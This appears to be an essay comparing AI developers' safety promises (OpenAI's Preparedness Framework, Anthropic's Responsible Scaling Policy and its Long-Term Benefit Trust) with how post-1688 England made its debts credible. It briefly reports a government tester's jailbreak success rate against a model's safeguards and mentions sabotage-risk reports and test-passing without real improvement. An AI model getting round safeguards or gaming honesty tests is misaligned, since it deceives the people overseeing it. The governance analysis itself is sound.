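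OpenAI's framework is strictest at Critical, the level above High, where the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating.

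OpenAI says the delays were costly, and they suggest that the company took the danger seriously. But OpenAI did not say in the August announcement whether its stricter controls met the Critical standard that the framework requires. Readers could not tell from the announcement whether OpenAI had halted development as promised or had slowed down on its own terms.

### Rewriting a promise so that a stranger can check it

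Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its exact goal and what evidence would be enough to show that the goal was met. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model falls short of this. Before GPT-5.3-Codex was released, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, spent about ten hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. It found a single method that worked on 78 percent of a set of prohibited hacking requests when testers could try each request up to 200 times. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimized, reasoning mainly that such methods are hard to find and that its monitoring would catch people who used them. Because the promise contains no number, an outsider can't say that this judgment was wrong.

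A version that a stranger could check might have the following terms. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Element | Term of the promise |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of 200 secret hacking requests that outside testers get the model to fulfil after 40 hours of work, with up to 200 attempts at each request |
| Limit | 5 percent. Above that, the developer does not release the model |
| Date | The result appears at least seven days before the release of any new or updated model or mode, including coding models |
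| Evidence | The exact version of the model, the testers' instructions, the scoring rules and the full results, with the requests themselves to follow after a year |
| Publisher | The testing body, on its own website |

With these terms, a breach would be nearly as plain as a missed interest payment. Anyone could look for the result on the day of a release, and if it was missing or above 5 percent, the developer would have broken its promise. The date also explicitly covers updates, modes and coding models, which would have left less to argue about in the Google and xAI cases.

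Developers rarely publish enough evidence for outsiders to check whether a safety promise was kept. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a developer that reports its model refuses 94 percent of harmful prompts. To evaluate that figure, an outsider needs the prompts, the method of judging the answers, the scoring rules and the version of the model. The developer typically withholds the prompts and omits the instructions given to the people who rated the answers.

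Who publishes the result also matters. In August OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity by a model in training. The target is precise, but only OpenAI sees the alerts. Anthropic's new policy promises a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, so anyone can see if one is missing. But the specific improvements it plans are "public goals" on which Anthropic will grade itself. Outside reviewers could fill some of these gaps if they had enough access and independence.

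A precise limit may still be the wrong one. The ten-hour result suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed the test in the table by a wide margin. Yet if OpenAI is right that its monitoring stops the people who get past the model's refusals, the resulting delay would have added little safety. A developer could also meet the limit by making its model refuse anything that resembles hacking, which would hurt the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's monitor already raises many false alarms. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, about three quarters of the responses it flagged were neither harmful nor high-risk.

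Developers can also train a model to pass a test without reducing the danger the test is meant to measure. After Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just under the limit of 50. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but presumably means the rate of lying.) xAI may have made the model more honest, or it may have trained it just enough to pass that particular test. Outsiders cannot tell which from the score, and a model that lies 49 percent of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51 percent.

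A strict rule also puts pressure on the people who do the measuring. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But the more a developer stands to lose from a test result, the less outsiders can rely on the developer's own interpretation of it.

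Repayment was what lenders wanted, but a test score is only a rough guide to the danger the public wants to avoid. Some limits will therefore turn out to be badly chosen, and developers will need a way to correct them. But a developer that can change its limits on its own can also drop a good one because it has become inconvenient.

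## Whose consent is needed to change the promise

One remedy is to let the promiser change its promise only if somebody else agrees. North and Weingast think this made English governments believable after 1688.

### How Parliament's consent protected lenders

The early Stuarts could change the terms of a loan because they made, enforced and interpreted much of the law themselves. A king could issue a proclamation without Parliament and have his own courts enforce it. The most powerful of these, the Star Chamber, could in some cases reverse a judgment against the Crown, so a lender might win in the ordinary courts and still not get his money.

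Parliament's veto does little to restrain a king who can choose its members. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but the later Stuarts found another way to weaken their opponents. They gave many towns new charters that took the vote away from much of the opposition. In the mid-1680s those towns sent 104 members to Parliament, and only one was a Whig.

After the Revolution, the king could change a tax or the terms of a loan only with the consent of Parliament, where the owners of wealth could refuse him. In an emergency, king and Parliament could still agree to change such arrangements.

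North and Weingast give equal weight to the changes that stopped the king from getting around this veto. He could no longer make law by proclamation. He had less income of his own, so he could not govern for years without calling Parliament. He also lost the power to dismiss judges who ruled against him. Judges now kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them.

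North and Weingast give two reasons why a king would respect these rules once he had the money. First, he feared being dethroned, since the Crown's opponents had removed Charles I and James II within forty years and had now set out what conduct would justify removing another king. Second, Parliament agreed in return to vote enough taxes to pay for the government, which removed the usual motive for cheating lenders and let William fight the war he wanted.

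### Why Parliament did not cheat the lenders itself

North and Weingast admit that Parliament's motives were no better than the king's. Its members could have stopped the interest payments and spent the money on themselves.

Parliament could not act alone either. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the House of Commons could grant the money, and the House of Lords had to agree. Anyone who wanted to profit at the lenders' expense had to win over all three, and the independent courts might still block them. Parliament also lacked the means to interfere with property on a large scale, because reformers had dismantled the royal enforcement machinery in 1641 and many people would have resisted rebuilding it. Finally, the Whigs wanted limited government, and their supporters in business expected to be left alone.

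The last of these reasons depends on who was in power, so it belongs as much to the partisan explanation as to this one. The formal checks are not a complete answer either. North and Weingast concede that the designers of the settlement worried far more about the king than about Parliament, and that the checks on Parliament weakened in the later eighteenth century as the Crown lost power. Britain still kept paying its debts, so members of Parliament must have had some reason to want the lenders paid, whether or not anyone could stop them from defaulting.

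### A veto cannot raise money

Cox agrees that Parliament gained a powerful veto, but thinks North and Weingast identified the wrong one. He first notes that the taxes set aside for a loan often brought in too little.

The first large loan was for £1,000,000 at 14 percent, so the interest came to £140,000 a year. If the new excise duties had yielded only £110,000, the lenders would have been £30,000 short, and paying them in full would have required another tax. The King, Commons and Lords would all have had to agree to that tax, so any one of them could have caused a partial default by refusing. Cox argues that under these conditions a veto over default is "logically impossible".

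Extra veto points make a promise safer if breaking it requires action, but less safe if keeping it does. Suppose, for illustration, that the king, the Commons and the Lords each have a 30 percent chance of supporting a law to cancel a debt, and decide independently. The law then passes less than 3 percent of the time, whereas a king ruling alone would cancel the debt 30 percent of the time. Now suppose each has a 90 percent chance of supporting a tax needed to repay the lenders in full. All three agree only 73 percent of the time, so the lenders lose money in 27 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent if the king could decide alone.

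The objection applies only to shortfalls. When a tax brought in enough, the king still could not change the terms of the loan without Parliament, which had some value to lenders. The separate fund the government created in 1698 presumably also helped, because it could cover a shortfall without a new vote.

In Cox's view, Parliament gained a veto over new borrowing. The Commons had wanted one since at least 1682, when they resolved that anyone who lent to the Crown without Parliament's authority would be "judged an enemy of Parliament". William resisted until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and part of his customs revenue was about to expire. When Parliament granted a tax, it usually stated how much the king could borrow against it, but it never passed a general ban on unauthorised loans.

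Cox measured the change from the tax bills. Under Charles II (from 1672) and James II, Parliament authorised yearly loans that averaged about 5 percent of the Crown's annual income. In the first three years of William and Mary's reign, the figure was about 75 percent. War explains only part of the rise, because the figure was still 46 percent in 1699–1700, after the fighting had ended.

Parliament had good reason to want a say before the king borrowed. A king who could borrow alone could spend the money first and then leave Parliament to choose between a new tax and a default, when it was too late to refuse the debt.

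Lenders also had reason to care whether Parliament had authorised a debt. In the Stop of the Exchequer in 1672, Charles II defaulted on debts he had contracted alone but not on those Parliament had authorised. This is a single episode, but it came before the Revolution strengthened Parliament, so it suggests that Parliament's consent to new borrowing was valuable in itself. According to Cox, most constitutions today require the legislature to authorise new debt, while relatively few restrict default.

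### Changing a promise and starting a project

An AI developer could likewise need an overseer's approval either for any weakening of its safety framework or for starting risky projects.

A veto over changes to the framework works best when the developer has promised not to do something. A developer that has promised not to release a certain kind of model must either get consent or openly break its word before it can sell one. But many safety promises require money, staff and chips, and a manager can break those by refusing a budget request, without changing the text. Insiders say this happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, and a veto over amendments would not have helped it.

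The veto is also weak if a developer has already trained a dangerous model and the required safeguards are not ready. An overseer can refuse to lower the standard, but that does not produce the safeguards. By then the developer has spent the money for training, its rivals may be close behind, and its own staff may already be using the model. The overseer is much like a Parliament that learns of a loan after the king has spent it.

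An overseer who had to approve a training run before it began would decide before that pressure builds up. Parliament voted a tax along with each long-term loan. The overseer could similarly refuse approval unless the developer showed that it had paid for the safeguards the new model was likely to need and would have them ready in time.

The comparison is looser here, because members of Parliament could work out what a loan at 14 percent would cost, whereas developers do not know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it. An overseer would therefore have to give consent in stages, such as before training, before wide use inside the company and before release. Some projects also have no clear beginning, because developers keep improving models they have already built. An overseer that gets blamed for disasters but gets no credit for useful models may also refuse too often.

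### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop of any developer. The nine published versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy show how that promise changed.

| Versions | When Anthropic would stop | How much rivals mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its models outgrew its safeguards | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Whenever a model needed safeguards and neither these nor an equivalent stopgap was ready | It could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without similar ones |
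| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals could show that they had contained the risk | The commitment to delay depends on them |

The first version introduced AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A more capable model required a higher level of protection. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with those requirements. It also said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

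There was one narrow exception. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version widened this exception considerably. Under a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the text in force until February 2026, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total danger. It would still have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to act.

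Anthropic also relaxed several smaller terms around the time they began to constrain it. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its original promise to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by employees with access to the model weights.

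Anthropic gave plausible reasons for these changes. It said, for instance, that the three-month interval led to rushed testing. But a lender would have begun to worry if a borrower kept finding good reasons to change the terms just before a payment was due.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, though it was becoming hard to be sure. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to show in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the promise to pause. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it did not believe the old policy required one.

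### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

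In its announcement, Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. To support its warning that one company might be unable to provide the higher safeguards alone, it cited a study by RAND, an American research institute. The study found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

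This resembles Cox's shortfall, because the means of providing the promised safeguards did not exist and a veto over the text would not have created them. But a developer without adequate safeguards can still keep its word by stopping, whereas a king with no money cannot pay his lenders. Stopping would have been expensive, perhaps ruinously so. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had not yet happened.

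The remaining pledges to delay are narrow. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained or it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither pledge applies if several developers are level and one of them is careless, the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances but has not promised to.

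These conditions now matter in practice. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met that threshold because of what it expected from future models.

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, share some of that concern. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse. A company that broke a promise to pause would at least have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but a company that admits to a high risk in a report and justifies going ahead will not.

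They nevertheless came to view the policy more favourably overall as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it admitted this than left the promise in place and invoked the footnote. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models and explain its decisions to proceed.

A promise nobody expects the company to keep has little value. But the old policy somewhat influenced the company's behavior, even if its last resort was doubtful. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, because it needed them to comply. If staff no longer believe that missing safeguards will stop a launch, they will feel less pressure to build them.

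### Who had to agree

No outsider had to approve the February change. Under the 2025 text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, proposed changes. The board of directors approved them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to represent its public mission. Anthropic had announced essentially the same rule in 2023 and kept it in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

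The board had to consult the Trust but did not need its consent. The announcement of the change does not include the trustees' advice. The consultation rule is also part of the policy, so the board could change that too, whereas William III could not change Parliament's role on his own.

Version 3.0 gave the Trust one real veto. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model, and a major part of its reasoning is that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

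This is closer to Cox's veto over borrowing than to a veto over the text, but it may come too late. Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, and they cover models already public. The policy does not clearly require the Trust's approval before a release, and it does not specify who decides whether the argument about rivals played a major part.

Williams and Freund suggest a simpler rule, under which the board would have to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. The decision would then come at the right moment, though a body inside the company would still make it. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

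### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The Trust has more influence over who sits on the board than over what the board decides. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and rules meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their own successors without a public vote.

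Their power comes from a special class of shares. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that these shares at first entitled the Trust to elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three. The Trust can now elect most of the board, so trustees who objected to the February change could replace directors who had voted for it. But the promise would stay dropped until a new board was willing to overrule the company's managers and restore it.

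A clause in the Trust's rules also lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post quotes the Harvard article's defense of the clause as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The clause makes sense as protection for investors, but they are also the people most likely to lose money from a safety promise.

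Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, gives a company owned by its seven co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the Trust elects. Fortune described the terms that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The founders choose who acts for the holding company. They keep the vote even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the company for 90 days. The Trust's powers have no end date, but they can still be amended.

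How safe the Trust is depends on the amendment rule. If the founders' shares count towards the supermajority, other stockholders cannot weaken the Trust without them, but the founders would need little help to weaken it themselves. With a two-thirds threshold, for example, they would need only about a third of the remaining votes.

The founders' majority may protect Anthropic's safety work from impatient investors, but it does not protect the public from the founders, who include the people running the company. The English equivalent would be giving the king a veto over changes to his own loans.

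No refusal by the Trust has become public. That is weak evidence that it has never refused anything, because Anthropic's published list of revisions includes only those that took effect. The trustees may have persuaded the board to drop other revisions. The founders' share is too new to have a record.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, agreed on certain conditions not to oppose the plan. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, listed them in a public statement on 28 October.

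The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. A committee of the foundation can also halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Because this veto applies to the release itself, the committee could still use it if OpenAI weakened its Preparedness Framework, which is an advantage over the Trust's right to be consulted. But the committee's veto comes later in the process than the veto over borrowing that Cox describes, because OpenAI will already have trained the model.

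The committee's independence is less certain. The foundation's directors choose their own successors, and the conditions require only two of them, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The rest can sit on both boards and so supervise themselves.

The attorneys general have no veto over changes to safety promises either. Delaware's must receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, and could go to court if the company broke the agreement. But the right to notice doesn't include a right to block changes, and a rewritten safety framework might not count as a change in governance. The attorneys general did use their influence when OpenAI needed their agreement to reorganise. Parliament had similar influence when William needed money, but he had to keep coming back for more.

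Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. So if it has never halted one, outsiders cannot tell whether it saw no need to or was afraid to.

OpenAI's directors have used a stronger power once, when the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it, and did not cite a broken safety promise. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. All but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

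The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they lacked the support that Parliament had in 1688, when James II had turned even his own followers against him. Altman's staff and investors wanted him to stay, and they could take the company's value elsewhere. The safety committee's power to hold back a single model may be easier to use, because staff and investors are less likely to abandon a company over a delayed release than over the loss of its chief executive.

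## What borrowing and interest rates show about 1688

If Parliament's consent made the Crown's promises believable, lenders should have lent the Crown more money, charged it less interest, or both. North and Weingast argue that lenders did both. The table combines their figures for total debt with the interest on selected long-term loans.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans |
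|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | No such loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 14% in 1693; 14% and 8% in 1694 |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1700 | £14.2 million | 8% in 1698 |
| 1714 | £36.2 million | 6.25% in 1707 |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% in 1721 |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 4% in 1728; 3% in 1731 |
| 1740 | £47.4 million | 3% in 1739 |

Before the Revolution the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at interest rates from 6 to 30 percent. In 1688 government debt was between 2 and 3 percent of national income. Nine years later it was about 40 percent, and by 1720 it was roughly as large as national income. The new government did not cheat its lenders through inflation, since prices rose by only about a fifth between 1690 and 1710 and then fell back.

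A government that wants to borrow more normally has to pay higher interest. After 1688 the English government borrowed far more at lower rates, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders saw less risk in lending to it. They accept that economic conditions helped, but think the change was too large and sudden to be explained by those conditions alone.

The starting rate of 14 percent makes the fall in interest rates look steeper than it was. In March 1694 Parliament approved one loan at 14 percent and another, which set up the Bank of England, at 8 percent. Both loans were made under the same constitution, but the people who lent at 8 percent also got shares in a new bank with valuable privileges, so they presumably accepted less interest. Part of the early fall therefore reflects a change in what lenders received for their money.

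### Forty years of high interest

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, compared the cost of British government debt from 1690 to 1790 with the cost of borrowing elsewhere in Europe. They found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than countries that protected property less. The growth of its debt also looks less exceptional beside Holland's, because Britain owed less per person until about 1780.

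Sussman and Yafeh report in a 2004 working paper that the risk premium, the extra interest lenders demand because they may not be repaid, rose in the decades after 1688. Even in North and Weingast's own selection of loans, the government paid 6.3 percent in 1697 and still paid 6.25 percent ten years later. Domestic politics gave lenders another reason for caution. In *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, Pincus and Robinson regard the Revolution as a turning point but argue that it made government less predictable by starting a long period of bitter party conflict. Rates rose again after 1710, when the Whigs lost power.

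British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which limits how much of any fall the English constitution can explain. If British rates drop from 8 to 6 percent while Dutch rates drop from 4 to 3, about half of the British fall probably has a cause the two countries share.

The historian Stephan Epstein emphasised how far behind other governments England had started. Cox quotes his figures for the early 1690s, when the English Crown was paying 10 percent on short-term loans while those governments were borrowing long-term.

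| Borrower | Interest in the early 1690s |
|---|---|
| English Crown | 10% |
| Habsburg Austria | 5–6% |
| France | 5% |
| Venice | 4–5% |
| Dutch Republic | 3–3.75% |

Epstein argues that England was late to adopt continental methods, above all a consolidated debt, in which a state's general revenue backs its loans. On this view, English rates fell after 1700 mostly because England was catching up. France is the most awkward case for North and Weingast, because its king had no parliament that could stop him from defaulting, yet he paid half the interest rate that William III did.

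Cox replies that continental kings could back long-term loans because they had broken their parliaments and controlled taxation themselves. In Castile, for instance, the Crown's long-term debt grew about sixteenfold during the sixteenth century while its revenue grew about fifteenfold. English kings needed Parliament to vote new taxes, so they could not credibly promise to pay interest for decades. William understood long-term debt well when he took the throne, but England had none until his bargain with Parliament in 1693.

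That is a good answer to the claim that England merely lacked the technique. But it also changes North and Weingast's argument, because Cox's lenders care mainly about whether the borrower can raise the money, and an absolute king who controls his taxes can do that.

Comparisons between countries are also weak evidence because governments choose their institutions. *Political Institutions and Sovereign Borrowing*, Saiegh's study of nineteenth-century Argentina, models governments that make this choice and differ in how risky they are to lend to. In the model, constraints lower a government's borrowing costs. But if the governments that accept constraints are mostly those with bad records, they may pay no less interest than governments that never needed constraints. The Stuarts had a bad record, so merely matching its neighbours' interest rates may have been an achievement for England.

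### London borrowed cheaply before the Revolution

In *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, Sussman uses the accounts of the Corporation of London, the city's government, to build a yearly series of the interest rate it paid. The rate fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century, mostly in step with Amsterdam, and briefly reached 4 percent around 1680. Meanwhile, the Corporation borrowed in more ways and from more people, and its lenders increasingly sold their loans on to others. Sussman's statistical analysis suggests that these developments helped London's rates converge with Amsterdam's.

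*The Bell Jar*, by Flandreau, Galimard and colleagues, reports a similar finding for eighteenth-century merchants. It calculates interest rates from the prices of bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay a sum in another city. If a bill payable now costs £100 and one for the same sum payable in two months costs £99, the buyer of the second earns about 1 percent for waiting two months, or 6 percent a year. Rates calculated this way were low in Amsterdam, London and Paris. The researchers infer that the three cities already shared a capital market before the British government reformed its finances.

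So the Revolution did not create cheap credit in London, but these studies support North and Weingast in one respect. When the Corporation could borrow at about 4 percent, the Crown was paying 6 to 30 percent. Savings were available, but lenders distrusted the king in particular.

The Corporation's record also shows that a low interest rate does not prove a loan is safe. In 1683, about three years after borrowing at 4 percent, the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt.

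### Private property and private loans

North and Weingast also argued more broadly that the Revolution made all property more secure and helped private borrowers too. They point out, for example, that yearly trade in short-dated securities grew from £300,000 in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s.

The economic historian Gregory Clark tested the claim using the return on English property, the yearly rent divided by the price. A farm that rents for £50 a year and sells for £1,000 returns 5 percent. If buyers fear that the king might seize it, they may offer only £800, which raises the return to 6.25 percent. A revolution that removed this fear would push the return back down. Clark found no such fall after 1688 and concluded, in a passage that Pincus and Robinson quote, that "secure private property rights existed in England at least as early as 1600".

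This is strong evidence against the broader claim but weak evidence on government debt, because a landowner could feel secure on his farm and still refuse to lend the king money.

*The Glorious Revolution's Effect on English Private Finance* (Quinn 2001) compares public and private borrowing, using one London banker's loans from 1680 to 1705. The risk premium on government debt seems to have fallen after the Revolution, but private borrowers paid higher interest rates than before. Quinn suggests that the government competed with them for savings during the war, and that confidence in the new regime increased the demand for loans once peace returned. Quinn's later survey, *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, reports that the government paid 4 percentage points more than private borrowers during the war, but slightly less than they did between 1698 and 1705.

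Such a gap can close because the government's rate falls or because private rates rise. If the government pays 10 percent and private borrowers pay 6, the premium is 4 points. If both end up paying 8, the premium disappears, but the government's rate has fallen by only 2 points.

Legal limits on interest also distort the comparison between government and private rates. Private lenders could not charge more than 6 percent until 1714, or more than 5 percent after that, while the government was free to offer 14. Suppose that during a war before 1714, a merchant would have had to pay 8 percent in a free market. His recorded rate would be at most 6. If the government paid 10, its measured premium would be 4 points, but 2 of those would come from the legal limit rather than distrust of the government.

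Temin and Voth's *Private borrowing during the financial revolution* uses the early eighteenth-century ledgers of Hoare's, a small London bank, to show how much the legal limit on interest rates mattered. With few exceptions, the bank lent at the legal maximum or not at all. Across 487 loans, the rate a customer paid had no significant relation to the rate the government was paying. When the legal maximum fell by one percentage point in 1714, the bank's rates fell by almost exactly the same amount.

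Since Hoare's could not charge risky customers more, it chose its customers carefully. Its top 20 clients received 69 percent of its lending between 1705 and 1709, and about half of its lending was secured by assets such as land, silver or shares. Economists call it credit rationing when a lender who does not trust a borrower lends less, or for a shorter time, instead of charging more. Credit rationing makes private interest rates a poor guide to lenders' confidence.

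### War and the danger of a Stuart return

Lenders to William III also had to consider whether his government would survive. James II had fled to France, and his supporters, the Jacobites, hoped to put him or his son on the throne. Either would have had little reason to repay money that Parliament had borrowed to keep him out.

The danger of a Stuart return could keep interest rates high even if everyone trusted Parliament. Suppose a lender can earn 5 percent safely elsewhere. He believes Parliament will always pay, but sees a 4 percent chance each year that the Stuarts will return and wipe out the debt. He needs about 9.4 percent interest to match the safe return on average. If the chance drops to 1 percent, he needs only about 6.1 percent, although his opinion of Parliament has not changed.

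Wells and Wills looked for this fear in the share prices of companies such as the Bank of England and the East India Company. A Stuart return threatened these companies directly because they owed their charters to Parliament and held much government debt. Quinn reports that their shares rose greatly after the peace treaty of 1697, which left William on the throne. They fell when James's son tried to invade Scotland in 1708, but the effect was mostly temporary. Peace was also good for trade, which probably explains some of the rise in 1697.

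In *Institutions, deficits, and wars* (2012), Sussman and Yafeh extended their series on British debt to 1850 and still found that war was the main cause of changes in its cost. They measured the danger Britain faced by the size of its navy. They explain this by saying that lenders worried about the outcome of each war and demanded a higher risk premium.

An older explanation is that temporary military spending raises interest rates by using resources that people would otherwise consume. Barro (1986), in *Government Spending, Interest Rates, Prices, and Budget Deficits in the United Kingdom*, searched 1701 to 1918 for large deficits unconnected with war and found only two. One financed compensation to slaveowners in 1835–36, and the other followed a political dispute over income tax in 1909–10. Interest rates did not move unusually in either case, so a large deficit does not seem to have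 been enough to raise them. But these are only two cases, and the London market was much larger by then than in the 1690s.

War strongly affected interest rates, so the high rates after 1688 do not prove that lenders distrusted Parliament. The premium on government debt vanished after 1697, but that may have been because the war had ended rather than because lenders had come to trust Parliament.

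### Why distrust may not raise the interest rate

Cox's main reply to the evidence on interest rates is that lenders probably rationed credit to the Crown. He draws on a model by the economist James Robinson, in which lenders respond to the risk of default only by lending less. A higher interest rate would increase that risk, because the king would save more by refusing to pay.

Suppose that the lost trust and other penalties from defaulting would hurt a king as much as losing £110,000, so he repays any debt up to that amount. Lenders know this, and they can earn 5 percent elsewhere.

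| Loan | Interest | Amount due | What the king does |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 5% | £105,000 | Repays |
| £100,000 | 14% | £114,000 | Defaults |
| £150,000 | 5% | £157,500 | Defaults |

A lender who charges 14 percent to protect himself turns a safe loan into a bad one, so the sensible course is to charge 5 percent and lend no more than about £104,800. If a new constitution raises the cost of default to £550,000, the king becomes five times as creditworthy, and lenders will provide up to about £524,000, still at 5 percent.

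Lenders may also fear that the king will lose his throne. If there is a 10 percent chance that an invasion wipes out the debt whatever the king intends, lenders must charge 16.7 percent interest to earn 5 percent on average. A king who borrowed £90,000 at that rate would owe £105,000 and would still repay it. The most they can safely lend falls only slightly, to about £94,300. In this example, the risk of losing the throne mainly raises the interest rate, while doubt about the king's willingness to pay reduces the size of the loan.

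Rationing by lenders would reconcile much of the English evidence. The new constitution gave the Crown more reason to pay, and the amount it could borrow rose quickly. But the constitution could not remove the risk of losing a war to France, and the interest rate continued to follow the wars. Cox does not think lenders relied on rationing alone. In another model he considers more realistic, distrust affects both the amount and the rate, but the amount changes by a larger percentage.

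Rationing also leaves gaps in the historical record, because a loan that lenders refused to make has no interest rate to record. The Crown had no voluntary long-term loans before 1693, so there is no long-term rate from the years when lenders trusted it least. The series starts at 14 percent, when lenders had just come to trust the Crown enough to make such loans.

For this reason Cox separates long-term from short-term debt. Funded debt was zero from 1600 to 1693, then grew to £1.2 million in 1695, £4.1 million in 1705 and £29.6 million in 1715. Short-term debt had been around £1 million since the 1630s but was about five times as large by 1695.

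Interest rates on long-term and short-term debt also moved differently. According to Sussman and Yafeh's figures, which Cox uses, the cost of long-term debt fell steadily from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699. The war lasted until 1697, so peace cannot explain the first part of that fall. Short-term rates fell less, from 10 percent in the early 1690s to between 7 and 9 percent in the rest of the decade. Cox suggests that long-term lenders at first demanded extra interest because the borrower and the type of loan were both new.

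Cox's figures, compared with North and Weingast's totals, suggest that even the supply of credit improved more gradually than it first appears. In 1695 funded debt was only about a seventh of the total, although the £1.2 million counted as funded seems to be the Bank of England's loan alone, and including the two loans at 14 percent would raise the share to about a third. By 1715 the share was roughly four fifths. Lenders were willing to lend the new government a great deal almost at once, but for the first years most wanted their money back soon. The government may also have relied on short loans because they were quicker to arrange in wartime.

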